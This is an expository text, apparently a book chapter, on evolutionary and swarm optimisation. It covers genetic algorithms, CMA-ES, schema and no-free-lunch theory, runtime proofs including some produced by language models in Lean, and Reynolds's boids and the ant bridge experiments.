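Holland's genetic algorithm keeps a population of strings, usually of bits, and relies mainly on crossover. In each generation, it scores the strings, selects parents with probabilities that depend on the scores, crosses the parents over, and flips a few bits.

Suppose the task is to find the number from 0 to 31 with the largest square, with each number written as five bits. The answer is 31, or 11111, which scores 961. The four strings below come from David Fogel's *An Introduction to Simulated Evolutionary Optimization* (1994), and the draws that follow are one of many possible outcomes.

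| String | Number | Score | Chance in each draw | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1 |

The scores add up to 1,170 and average 292.5. Each string's chance of being drawn is its share of the total, so 11000 has a chance of 576/1,170 in every draw. The algorithm draws four times, and a string can come up more than once.

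Next, the algorithm pairs the drawn strings at random, cuts both members of a pair at the same random place and swaps the ends.

| Parents | Cut after | Children | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 and 11000 | fourth bit | 01100 and 11001 | 144 and 625 |
| 11000 and 10011 | second bit | 11011 and 10000 | 729 and 256 |

The third child, 11011, combines the high-value start of one parent with the end of the other, and it scores higher than every string in the first population.

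The last step is mutation. Fogel gives typical rates of 0.001 to 0.01 per bit. Even at 0.01, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 bits flips. Suppose one bit does flip, changing 10000 to 10100, which represents 20 and scores 400. The new population is then 01100, 11001, 11011 and 10100, with an average score of 474.5.

Most of that gain came from selection, which raised the average score from 292.5 to 420.5 before any string had changed. Crossover raised it to 438.5, and the lucky mutation accounted for the remainder. If the mutation had flipped the first bit of 10000 instead, that string's score would have dropped from 256 to 0.

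The example also shows several of the method's weaknesses. Although 11000 was by far the best string, there was a 7% chance that all four draws would miss it. Many versions therefore copy the best string into the next generation automatically, which researchers call elitism.

Fogel points out another flaw in choosing parents in proportion to score. Adding 10,000 to every score keeps the strings in the same order but moves all their chances of being chosen to between 24% and 26%. Selection then barely favours the better strings, even though the problem hasn't changed. Choosing parents by rank avoids this, as does tournament selection, where the algorithm picks a few strings at random and takes the best of them.

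Binary coding can also make small changes in a number difficult. Moving from 15 (01111) to 16 (10000), for example, means flipping all five bits. Holland favoured binary strings because of his schema theorem, a mathematical account of how patterns of bits spread through a population. However, Fogel cites findings by Zbigniew Michalewicz that, for problems with continuous variables, using ordinary decimal numbers is faster and gives more precise and consistent results.

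### Evolving programs and predictors

Genetic programming, which John Koza popularized with his 1992 book of that name, evolves programs instead of fixed-length strings. Koza's method represents each program as a tree, where each operation is a branching point and its inputs are the branches below it. The program x·x + 1 has an addition at the top, with a multiplication on one branch and the number 1 on the other. Crossover swaps a whole branch of one tree for a whole branch of another, so the children are still programs that can run, whereas cutting a program's text at random would usually produce nonsense.

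Suppose an engineer has measured outputs of 0, 2, 6 and 12 for inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and wants a formula that fits them. The score is the total error, so lower is better. The candidate x·x + 1 has an error of 4, and x − 3 has an error of 26. If crossover swaps the 1 in the first for the x in the second, the children are x·x + x, which has no error, and 1 − 3, which has an error of 28.

A formula can score perfectly and still be wrong. The formula x·x + x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also fits all four measurements, because the added part is zero at each one. At x = 4, the first formula gives 20 and the second gives 44. More measurements would distinguish these two, but infinitely many formulas fit any finite set of points.

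A person can read a short evolved formula and judge whether it makes sense. This gets harder as programs grow, and they tend to grow much longer without getting better, a problem known as bloat. *Evolutionary Algorithms and Engineering Applications* (2026), a survey of 312 publications, still lists uncontrolled growth and heavy computation as the main difficulties of genetic programming, but recommends the method where people need a result they can interpret. Researchers have also used genetic programming to design physical things such as circuits and antennas.

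Lawrence Fogel's evolutionary programming began with a different kind of candidate, the finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. When a symbol arrives, the machine's rules determine which symbol it puts out and which state it moves to. Fogel scored the machines on how well they predicted the next symbol in a sequence. Bäck and colleagues describe mutations that could change an output or a transition between states, add or delete a state, or change the starting state. There was no crossover, because evolutionary programming treated each candidate as a whole species, and species do not interbreed. Later versions worked on lists of continuous numbers, much like evolution strategies. Each solution was compared with several others chosen at random, and those that won the most comparisons became parents.

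### Step sizes that evolve

The one-fifth rule tunes a single step size from outside, and Rechenberg derived it for one parent and one child. Schwefel's alternative was to let step sizes evolve. Every candidate carries its own σ, and mutation changes σ before using it to change the design:

σ′ = σ·exp(τz₀)

x′ = x + σ′z

Here z₀ is a single random number from the same bell curve, and a common first choice for τ is 1/√N. With 25 variables, τ is 0.2, so a draw of +1 raises σ by 22% and a draw of −1 lowers it by 18%. The algorithm doesn't score σ directly, but unsuitable step sizes tend to produce poor designs, and selection removes them along with those designs.

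The order of the two lines matters. If mutation changed the design first, a good design could survive together with a new σ that was not used to produce it. Bäck and colleagues cite experiments by Gehlhaar and Fogel in which the order strongly affected performance.

Evolving step sizes also led Schwefel to a selection method that discards every parent, however good. Suppose μ parents produce λ children. In a (μ+λ) strategy, the best μ of the parents and children combined become the next parents. In a (μ,λ) strategy, the next parents are chosen only from the children. Beyer and Schwefel recall that this "seemed to climb to the top of mount nonsense" to critics.

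Comma selection helps when σ is much too large and nearly every child is worse than its parent. Plus selection then keeps the parents, along with their bad step sizes. Comma selection replaces them with the least bad children, which tend to have smaller step sizes, so the search recovers. If about one mutation in five succeeds, each parent needs at least five children for this to work.

With comma selection, unlike in the five-bit search, the best design can be lost and the score can fall. The search can even move steadily away from the optimum. Keeping a copy of the best design so far saves that design but does not stop the search from getting worse. Bäck and colleagues report that Frank Kursawe made a strategy with 15 parents and 100 children diverge on the round bowl, one of the easiest problems, by combining separate step sizes for each variable with an unsuitable form of recombination.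 An adaptive search can therefore fail on a simple problem because of how its parts interact.

Evolution strategies often recombine parents by averaging them, and Hans-Georg Beyer's explanation of why this helps differs from the usual explanation of crossover in genetic algorithms. Holland's followers held that crossover combines different good parts from different parents. In Beyer's account, a successful mutation has a useful component that points towards the optimum and a random one that points off to the side. The useful components of several parents point in roughly the same direction, so averaging keeps them, while the sideways components largely cancel. With nine parents, the sideways part can shrink to a third of its size. Beyer and Schwefel add that it proved surprisingly hard to find test problems that support the explanation given by Holland's followers. Both explanations could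 still be correct, since one string can gain from both effects.

### CMA-ES

A single step size, σ, makes the cloud of possible children round. A separate step size for each variable can stretch the cloud along the axes, but improvement often requires changing several variables together. Making a wing longer, for example, may help only if it also becomes thicker. Tilting the cloud lets it stretch in such directions. Schwefel had investigated tilted clouds by 1975, but computers were too slow and populations too small for the idea to be widely adopted. In 1996, Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier introduced an efficient way to learn the tilt, called covariance matrix adaptation, or CMA-ES.

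The method keeps a centre m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which is a table of numbers describing how far the cloud extends in each direction. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, explains each generation as follows. The algorithm first draws λ candidates:

xₖ = m + σyₖ, where yₖ is a random step with covariance C

It then ranks them and moves the centre to a weighted average of the best μ:

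m ← w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_μx_μ

Here x₁ is the best candidate, x₂ the second best, and so on. With two variables, the default is to draw six candidates and use the best three, with weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. If those three are at (3, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 0), the new centre is (2.56, 1.84).

Next, the algorithm adjusts the shape of the cloud. Leaving out some refinements, such as negative weights for the worst candidates, the formula is:

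C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + w_μy_μy_μᵀ)

The constants c₁ and c₂ are small learning rates. The first term slightly reduces the weight of the old shape. The last term stretches the cloud along the steps that led to the best candidates, since yyᵀ is the matrix that describes a spread along the direction of y. But yyᵀ is the same for a step forwards and a step backwards, so the last term doesn't record which way a step went. The middle term adds this information through p, a running total of the centre's recent moves in which older ones gradually count for less. Moves that keep going the same way build up in p, while moves back and forth cancel.

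In two dimensions, this is like searching for the lowest point on a map with a long, narrow valley running diagonally across it. The first cloud of candidates is round, and most land on the valley's sides. The few lowest ones lie near the valley floor, so the steps from the centre to those candidates run mostly along the valley. Adding these steps to C stretches the cloud diagonally, while its spread in other directions shrinks. After enough generations, the cloud is a thin ellipse along the valley floor, and most new candidates land near the floor.

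Hansen gives numbers for a simplified case in which only one step updates the matrix each time. The cloud starts as a circle of radius 1 and the learning rate is 0.17. The first successful step is (−0.59, −2.2), which points down and slightly to the left. Afterwards,

C = 0.83 × [1, 0; 0, 1] + 0.17 × [0.35, 1.30; 1.30, 4.84] = [0.89, 0.22; 0.22, 1.65]

where a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix. The circle has become an ellipse that reaches 1.31 along the direction of the step and 0.91 across it, tilted 15 degrees from the vertical. A second successful step, (0.97, 1.5), points up and to the right. It stretches the ellipse to 1.39 by 0.85 and tilts it to about 23 degrees.

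The overall step size has its own rule, which replaces the count of successes:

σ ← σ·exp[d(L/E − 1)]

L is the length of a second running total of the centre's moves, corrected for the shape of the cloud. E is its average length if selection were random, and d sets how strongly σ responds. If successive moves point the same way, L exceeds E and the steps grow, because fewer, longer steps would cover the same ground. If the moves cancel each other, the steps shrink. With d at 0.5 and L 20% above E, σ rises by about 10%.

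CMA-ES uses only the order of the candidates, so adding 10,000 to every score does not affect it. Rotating or stretching the whole problem has no effect either, provided that the starting cloud is rotated and stretched in the same way. A test result on one problem therefore applies to a whole family of problems. Hansen acknowledged that experiments strongly supported the belief that the best cloud follows the contours of the function, but that there was no rigorous proof at the time.

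Hansen also recommends stopping rules that serve as warnings. A run should stop if the cloud becomes extremely thin, if it grows by a factor of more than 10,000, or if the best scores do not change for many generations. When many candidates get the same score, he advises reconsidering the scoring function. These checks cannot show whether a better solution lies in another valley, so he suggests restarting with larger populations.

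### When evolution suits a problem

Evolutionary search depends on small changes in a design usually having small effects on its score, which Rechenberg called strong causality. Rechenberg (1989) answers the old objection that 5% of an eye is useless by listing stages that each improve on the last: a patch of light-sensitive cells, a hollow, a jelly covering, and finally a lens. Selection can't make gradual progress on a problem without such stages. Rechenberg's example is the search for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture, which implies that four fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. The conjecture is false, because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. But numbers that nearly satisfy the equation may be far from these, so a better score doesn't mean the search is closer to the answer.

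Gradient methods need even more regularity. They use the slope of the score with respect to every variable, and they are usually far faster where that slope exists and is easy to compute. On the round bowl, Hansen's figures imply that an evolution strategy working at its best shortens its steps by a factor of about 1.28 every N evaluations, where N is the number of variables. Getting a thousand times closer to the bottom therefore takes about 28N evaluations, or 280 for ten variables and 28 million for a million. The gradient lies along the line to the bottom, so a gradient method can get there in a single step of the right length.

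CMA-ES is also hard to use on large problems because its covariance matrix holds about half a million distinct numbers for 1,000 variables and 500 billion for a million. Researchers therefore train most neural networks with gradient methods, although they have trained some with simpler evolution strategies.

The case for evolution is strongest when there is no usable slope, because the score comes from a physical test or a simulation, jumps suddenly, or is very noisy. Hansen recommends CMA-ES for problems on which gradient-based methods fail for such reasons, though very noisy scores can upset its step-size control too. Nicușan (2025) describes HARPPP, a system that designs equipment for industrial processes involving mixtures of materials. CMA-ES proposes a shape, software draws it, and a fluid simulation scores it. The project evaluated 3,000 designs this way, and the simulation could rule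 out extreme shapes before anyone built them. Schwefel, by contrast, had to build his nozzles and test them in real flow. A search that uses a simulation may exploit the simulation's mistakes, so the winning design still needs a physical test.

*Evolutionary Algorithms and Engineering Applications* matches each evolutionary method to a type of problem. Genetic algorithms suit scheduling, routing and other tasks where good partial solutions can be combined. CMA-ES suits continuous problems whose variables interact strongly, as long as there are enough evaluations to learn the shape of the cloud of candidates. When evaluations are scarce, the survey often favours differential evolution. This method creates a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two existing candidates to a third. The recommendations draw on published applications, and researchers are more likely to publish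 successes than failures. They are a reasonable guide to what to try first, but an engineer with a new problem still needs to compare methods on it, using the same number of evaluations for each and many random seeds. The number of methods also keeps growing, and *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) offers a framework for modern variants of CMA-ES alone.

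## What mathematics can predict about evolutionary search, 1975 to 2026

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular search on a particular problem. John Holland's schema theorem of 1975 was an influential early attempt to do this for genetic algorithms.

### The schema theorem

A schema is a pattern of bits with wildcards. The schema 11***, for example, matches every five-bit string that starts with two ones. The theorem gives a lower limit on how many matching strings to expect in the next generation. White, in *Schema Theory*, builds it up from three steps:

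1. Selection. In a population with average score f̄, a string that scores f gets f/f̄ copies on average. If m strings match schema H and their average score is f(H), they get m·f(H)/f̄ copies between them.
2. Crossover. A string of l bits can be cut in l − 1 places. If the first and last fixed bits of H are δ places apart, the cut falls between them with probability δ/(l − 1). If pairs cross over with probability p_c, the schema survives with a probability of at least 1 − p_c·δ/(l − 1).
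3. Mutation. Each of the schema's o fixed bits stays the same with probability 1 − p_m, so they all do with probability (1 − p_m)ᵒ.

Multiplying these gives the theorem, which *The Exact Schema Theorem* (2011) states formally:

E[m′] ≥ m · f(H)/f̄ · (1 − p_c·δ/(l − 1)) · (1 − p_m)ᵒ

Here E[m′] is the expected number of matching strings in the next generation. The formula gives a lower limit because the derivation ignores new matches. Two parents that don't match 11***, such as 10011 and 01101, can produce a child that does.

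The four strings in the previous section's number-squaring example had an average score of 292.5. Only 11000, which scored 576, matched 11***. Every pair crossed over, so p_c is 1, and with a mutation rate of 0.01 the lower limit is 1 × 1.97 × 0.75 × 0.98, or about 1.45. The example run produced two matches. The schema 1***0 matches the same high-scoring string, but every possible cut separates its fixed bits, so its lower limit is zero and the theorem gives no useful prediction.

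If a schema's average stayed a fraction c above the population's, and crossover and mutation destroyed no matches, the number of matches would grow in proportion to (1 + c)ᵗ over t generations. White derives this from the selection step. But c rarely stays constant, because the population's average rises as good strings spread. In the second generation of the example, the strings that match 11*** average 677 and the population averages 474.5, so the limit rises only from 2 matches to 2.1.

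We could work that out only because we had the whole second generation. The theorem gives an expected count for one schema but doesn't specify the other strings, whose scores determine the next average. Actual counts in small populations also stray from the expected ones. So nobody can predict a whole run by applying the formula repeatedly to the starting population.

The theorem also holds for every scoring function, including one where a single string scores highly and all the others score the same. A genetic algorithm has nothing to guide its search on such a problem. The theorem therefore can't explain why genetic algorithms do well on some problems and badly on others.

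### The Royal Road experiments

Holland also proposed a stronger idea, the building-block hypothesis, that a genetic algorithm works well when it can combine short, high-scoring schemas into longer ones that score even higher. In the early 1990s, Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and Holland designed scoring functions called Royal Roads that should have been ideal for this.

The simplest test problem uses strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A string scores 8 points for each block that is all ones, and nothing for a partly correct block. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, which change a single string one bit at a time. They ran each method 200 times.

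| Method | Average evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Hill climber that flips a random bit and accepts equal or better scores | 6,179 |
| Two hill climbers that accept only better scores | never found it within 256,000 |

The random hill climber was about ten times as fast as the genetic algorithm. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, say it beat the other two climbers because it accepts equal scores. Most bit flips leave the score unchanged, so a climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck almost at once, while one that also accepts ties can keep changing bits until it completes a block.

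The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of what the researchers call hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its third block but has several zeros in its fourth. Because it scores highly, its descendants fill the population, and they carry the same zeros. Strings with a better fourth block die out, and the algorithm has to rediscover the bits it has lost.

Mitchell and colleagues could predict the hill climber's time. One block takes 301.2 evaluations on average, slightly more than its 256 possible patterns. After that, some flips fall in finished blocks and achieve nothing, so the second block takes 8/7 as long as the first, and the last takes eight times as long. The total is

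301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) = 6,549

which is within about 6% of the measured average.

They also analysed an idealized genetic algorithm, which draws random strings, saves any finished blocks and combines them immediately. It would need only about 700 evaluations, but it must be told in advance which blocks to look for, and that requires already knowing the answer. A real genetic algorithm can come closer to this ideal with a large population and slow selection. On a 128-bit Royal Road with gentler rewards, the real algorithm reached the intermediate levels faster than the hill climber, though neither reached the top level within a million evaluations.

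The building-block hypothesis gave the wrong prediction for the Royal Road, even though the Royal Road seemed to meet its conditions. The prediction was wrong because the hypothesis left out how selection reduces variety in the rest of the string. The hypothesis may still be right about some problems.

### No free lunch

Is there a search method that is best overall? Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that there isn't, if "overall" means an average over every possible scoring function. For any two algorithms A and B that never test the same candidate twice, and any sequence of scores y₁, …, y_m,

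Σ P(y₁, …, y_m | f, A) = Σ P(y₁, …, y_m | f, B)

where both sums run over all functions f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both algorithms. Climbing downhill is as good a way to find the highest point as climbing uphill.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates, each of which scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. Whichever candidate an algorithm tests first, four functions give it a 1 and four give it a 0. If it scores 1, four functions are still possible, and at either remaining candidate, two of them give a 1 and two give a 0. The first score therefore doesn't help the algorithm choose the second candidate. The same holds at the next step, so every algorithm gets each of the eight possible score sequences from exactly one function.

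The full proof extends this by induction. With X candidates and Y possible scores, each possible sequence of m scores comes from Y^(X−m) functions, whatever the algorithm. The result also covers algorithms that make random choices.

The usual reply is that practical problems are not an even sample of all functions. If candidates are 100 bits long and score 0 or 1, there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ possible scoring functions. Programs of up to a gigabyte can compute only a negligible fraction of these, so nearly all of the average comes from functions with no pattern that anyone could write down. In engineering problems, similar designs often have similar scores, a property Rechenberg called strong causality.

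Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems are not evenly distributed, but argue that the existence of a pattern alone is no reason to prefer a particular algorithm. Someone has to identify the pattern and choose an algorithm that suits it. They also show that the theorem holds for some much smaller sets of functions, such as all those made by shuffling one function's scores among the candidates. Even where the theorem holds, one algorithm may beat another by a wide margin on some functions and never lose by as much on any other.

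The theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that is best for every problem, but not one that is good for a specified kind of problem. In 2016, Altenberg wrote that researchers could not yet use theory to choose a technique from information about a problem, although they were making progress on specific models.

### Why counting ones takes n log n steps

The best-understood model is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm from the five-bit example, which flips each of its n bits with probability 1/n. On OneMax, where a string's score is its number of ones, Ingo Wegener's method gives a short proof of an upper limit on the expected time. The method sorts the strings into levels by score and adds up the expected time on each level. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (Doerr and Kötzing, 2021) explains it.

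A string with i ones has n − i zeros. One way to improve it is to flip exactly one zero and leave everything else alone, which happens with probability

pᵢ = (n − i) · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

Other improvements are possible, so the true chance is at least this high. If something happens with a chance of at least pᵢ at every step, the average wait for it is at most 1/pᵢ. The score never falls, so the search leaves each level at most once. Adding the waits gives

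expected time ≤ (1 − 1/n)⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ · n · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)

The first factor is never more than e, about 2.718, and the sum in the last bracket is close to ln n + 0.58. The limit therefore grows like n log n. For n = 100, it is 2.705 × 100 × 5.187, or about 1,403 steps. Most of these come near the end:

| Ones so far | Chance of improving, at least | Average wait, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2.7 steps |
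| 50 | 18% | 5.4 steps |
| 90 | 3.7% | 27 steps |
| 99 | 0.37% | 270 steps |

The last ten bits account for more than half of the total.

A lower limit is needed to show that the search must take this order of time. About half the bits in a random starting string are zeros, and each of them has to flip at least once. This takes about n ln n steps on average for large n, and about 450 when n is 100. The true average lies between the two limits. For a random start with n = 100, a more precise formula from Hwang and colleagues, quoted by Doerr and Kötzing, gives about 1,070 steps. The upper limit is too high because it assumes that the search starts with no ones and visits every level.

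### What a gap does to the running time

A jump function is OneMax with a gap just before the best string. The score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros are left. Beyond that point it drops, and it keeps getting worse with each further one until all n bits are ones, which is the best string. Small improvements lead the search to the edge of the gap, where it has to flip all k remaining zeros at once without changing anything else. The chance of this is (1/n)ᵏ(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the expected wait grows like nᵏ. For 100 bits:

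| Gap k | Average wait at the edge | Time at a million steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27,000 steps | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 2.7 million steps | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 26 billion steps | 7 hours |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ steps | 8 million years |

The search behaves exactly as it does on OneMax until it reaches the gap, because it compares strings only by rank. With a gap of 10, a run would make fast, steady progress to 90 ones and then almost certainly stop improving.

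A larger population doesn't help much if mutation is the only source of change. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) notes that the standard mutation-only methods need time at least on the order of nᵏ, whatever their population sizes. Crossover can do better. Suppose two strings each have five zeros, all in different places. A child that takes each bit from either parent at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ones in all ten places, compared with about 1 in 26 billion for mutation alone. But it is difficult to keep such different strings in the population, and the genetic algorithm failed to do so on the Royal Road.

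### Searches with several objectives

Engineers often want several things at once, such as a wing that is both light and strong. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The set of best trade-offs is the Pareto front, and algorithms such as NSGA-II and NSGA-III search for a population that covers it. The first proofs about NSGA-III's running time appeared only in 2023.

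The goal in OneMinMax, a basic test problem, is to maximize both the number of ones and the number of zeros in a string of n bits. Every string is Pareto-optimal, so the task is to hold at least one string for each number of ones from 0 to n. *Improved Runtime Guarantees for the SPEA2 Multi-Objective Optimizer* (2025) proves that SPEA2, an alternative to NSGA-II, needs at most on the order of (μ + λ)n + n² log n evaluations, where μ is the population size and λ the number of children per generation. NSGA-II needs on the order of μn log n, so an unnecessarily large population slows it more than SPEA2.

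*Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* (Opris, 2025) shows that NSGA-III also beats NSGA-II on this problem, by a factor of μ/n. But the result covers only populations up to about √(log n) times the minimum size, so the guaranteed gain is small, roughly a factor of 2 for 100 bits, ignoring constants.

Opris's newer result concerns crossover. Opris (2026), in *On the Impact of Crossover in Many-Objective Optimization*, analyses NSGA-III on jump functions with any even number of objectives, and finds that crossover can improve the limit on expected time exponentially. For most numbers of objectives, this compares two upper limits, and the version without crossover may in fact be faster than its limit. For four objectives, Opris also proves a lower limit without crossover, which makes the comparison much stronger. The lower limit exceeds the upper limit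 with crossover by a factor of

(k − 1)!/(μ²dᵏ)

where d is an unspecified constant. That factor becomes exponential only if the gap k grows almost as fast as the string. With 100 bits, one of the paper's theorems assumes a population of at least 5,202. At that size, and with d set to 1, the factor rises above 1 only when the gap reaches 12. Both limits are then around 10²⁰ generations. The theorem gives a sound reason to expect that crossover helps on large enough problems, but no usable running time for one of this size.

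### How fast evolution strategies close in on a minimum

For continuous variables, the usual question is how quickly the search approaches a minimum. Convergence is linear if, in the long run, the distance to the minimum shrinks by a constant factor per generation. If the distance shrinks by 1% per generation, each further decimal place of accuracy takes about 230 generations.

Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, traces the proofs from a (1+1) strategy on a round bowl in 2007 to CMA-ES in Gissler's 2024 doctoral thesis. The thesis covers ellipsoidal functions, which are bowls that may be stretched and tilted. Such a bowl looks the same at every scale, because zooming in doesn't change which of two points is lower. The proof depends on this property, so it doesn't cover functions with more than one minimum.

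Gissler's 2026 theorem removes that restriction for a simpler evolution strategy. The theorem applies near any local minimum where the function is smooth and curves upwards in every direction. For any chance of failure ε above zero, there are a distance r and a step size s such that a search starting within r of the minimum, with steps no larger than s, converges linearly with probability at least 1 − ε. The function can have any shape further away.

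The proof compares the search with one that uses the same random draws on a perfectly bowl-shaped function. Close to the minimum, the real function is almost a bowl, so both searches nearly always rank their candidates in the same order and make the same moves. Disagreements become rarer as the steps shrink, and the chance that the searches ever disagree is small. It isn't zero, because a draw from a bell curve can always land far away.

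In one experiment, Gissler ran the strategy on the ten-variable Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in dips, where the best possible score is 0. Runs that started close to the best point converged to it at the predicted rate, but runs that started near a dip with a worse score, about 2, converged just as reliably to that dip.

The theorem doesn't cover the adaptation of the cloud's shape, which gives CMA-ES its name, or the running total that adjusts its step size. It also assumes that the strategy adapts slowly. Although r and s exist, a user who doesn't know where the minimum is can't tell whether a run started within them.

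*Operator Calculus for Population-Based Optimization* (2026) analyses the average motion of the adapting cloud instead of its random steps. The proof requires the search to stay within a certain region. In a test with random steps, most runs left that region, but the typical run still improved at the predicted rate. The proof's conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, and leaving the region does not necessarily mean that a search has failed.

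### Proofs written by language models

Language models can now produce running-time proofs. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) had them invent search algorithms and prove limits on the algorithms' expected running times in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The study did not compare the algorithms by running them.

The models first had to define a measure, from 0 to 1, of how far a search is from its goal. They then had to prove that each step reduces this distance by at least ε with a probability of at least p, and that steps backwards are sufficiently rare and small. The expected time is then at most 4/(εp) steps. For OneMax with 100 bits, we can use the share of zeros as the distance, so ε is 1/100 and p is 0.0037. This gives a limit of about 108,000 steps, roughly a hundred times the true average, so a machine-checked limit can be correct but far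 too high to help with planning.

Twelve of 15 runs, across eight kinds of problem, ended with a checked limit. On one problem, a model designed an algorithm that needs on the order of n² evaluations, while the (1+1) algorithm needs exponentially many. When Lehre asked the models for an algorithm and proof in one go, they either copied the random search they had started with or left the proof unfinished.

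Three of the 12 limits either grew faster than any power of n or relied on a gap in the definition of running time. The definition counts only evaluations, so an algorithm can do any amount of other computation without increasing its running time. Lean verifies the proof against that definition, but someone still has to validate the definition by judging whether evaluations are the right thing to count.

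*SMCEvolve* (2026) gives what it calls the first convergence guarantee for searches in which a language model rewrites programs. Its upper limit on the computation needed depends partly on how well the model's changes explore the possible programs, which would be difficult to measure for a real model.

### What an overseer can use

Theorems about running time are useful for testing search software. On OneMax with 100 bits, the expected time is at most 1,403 steps from any starting string, so the chance of taking more than twice that, 2,806 steps, is at most a half. If the search is still running then, the chance that it will need more than another 2,806 steps is again at most a half. A correct program will therefore finish within 28,060 steps more than 99.9% of the time, and one that doesn't probably has a bug.

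A long expected time is weak evidence that a search will not succeed soon. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) shows that on a jump function, where the search must cross a gap, the wait behaves almost like repeated throws of a die with one winning side. The search therefore has a nearly 10% chance of crossing the gap in the first tenth of the average time. Running many searches at once also shortens the wait. With a gap of 3, a single search takes 2.7 million steps on average, but the first of a thousand parallel searches crosses after about 2,700.

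To apply any of these results to a real project, an overseer has to show that the project meets the assumptions. Showing this is easy for OneMax, but usually impossible when the score comes from a wind tunnel or a large simulation, because nobody can say how many gaps there are or how wide.

Even when their assumptions hold, the theorems rarely identify which solution a run will find. OneMax is an exception because it has only one best string. On OneMinMax, a theorem can guarantee that the final population will include a string with exactly 50 ones out of 100, but there are about 10²⁹ such strings, and the only way to find out which of them the algorithm will keep is to run it.

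## Swarms of simple agents, 1987 to 2026

In an evolutionary search, candidates compete for places in the population. The members of a swarm respond to each other instead.

### Reynolds's flocking rules

Craig Reynolds wanted flocks of birds for computer animation without having to draw a path for each bird. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in order of priority:

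1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
2. Match their speed and direction.
3. Stay close to them, by heading for the centre of the nearby group.

There is no leader and no planned route. The rules often produce different movements, and Reynolds at first averaged them. This worked fairly well until a boid approached an obstacle. If one rule steered it left and another right, the two nearly cancelled, and the boid could fly straight into a wall. He then set a fixed limit on each boid's acceleration and divided it among the rules in order of priority. For example, if the limit is 1 and collision avoidance needs 0.7, speed matching 0.5 and centring 0.4, then collision avoidance gets its full 0.7, speed matching gets the remaining 0.3, and centring gets nothing until the danger has passed.

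Boids respond only to their neighbours, and more strongly to closer ones. In an earlier version, every boid headed for the centre of the whole flock, so widely scattered boids all rushed to one point at once. With local rules, a flock can split to go around an obstacle, because a boid that stays near its neighbours is unaffected when the rest of the flock turns away.

Reynolds could repeat any run exactly because only the initial settings, such as starting positions, were random, and he used a restartable random-number generator to produce them. He still could not predict how a run would go. He enjoyed the surprises, though less as deadlines approached. He also found it hard to measure success objectively, and relied partly on viewers recognising the result as a flock. That test is reasonable for an animated film, but a swarm meant to solve a problem needs a numerical measure of how good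 its solutions are.

### Ants on two bridges

Ants can find a short route to food, a result anyone can measure. As they walk, many species leave a trail of pheromone, a chemical that other ants tend to follow. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who studied termites, used the word stigmergy for coordination through marks left in a shared environment. The insects don't need to meet, and a mark affects only those that come across it.

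*Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) describes an experiment in which Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by two bridges of equal length. The ants first chose at random. By chance, one bridge soon had slightly more pheromone, which attracted more ants, which left more pheromone, until the whole colony used that bridge. Over repeated trials, the colony settled on each bridge about half the time, so an observer could predict that it would settle on one bridge, but not which one.

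A later model gives the chance that the next ant takes bridge 1:

p₁ = (m₁ + k)ʰ / [(m₁ + k)ʰ + (m₂ + k)ʰ]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of ants that have already used each bridge. Simulations matched the experiments well with k at about 20 and h at about 2, which gives these chances:

| Ants so far on bridges 1 and 2 | Chance that the next ant takes bridge 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% |
| 10 and 5 | 59% |
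| 60 and 40 | 64% |
| 100 and 20 | 90% |

The constant k stops the first few ants from deciding the outcome. If it were 0, every ant would follow the first one. The exponent h exaggerates differences between the bridges. If it were 1, the colony would drift towards a random split instead of choosing one bridge. Researchers picked both values to fit the results, so the good match is not evidence that individual ants follow this formula.

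*Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989) tested ants on bridges of different lengths. Ants that happen to take the shorter bridge arrive sooner, so it gets pheromone earlier and attracts more of the ants that follow. The mathematics magazine Plus reports that when one route was twice as long as the other, all the ants eventually chose the shorter one in most trials. The same feedback can also keep ants on the longer bridge, and when the experimenters added the shorter one only after the ants had settled on the longer one, the colony mostly kept using the longer one.

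### Ant colony optimisation

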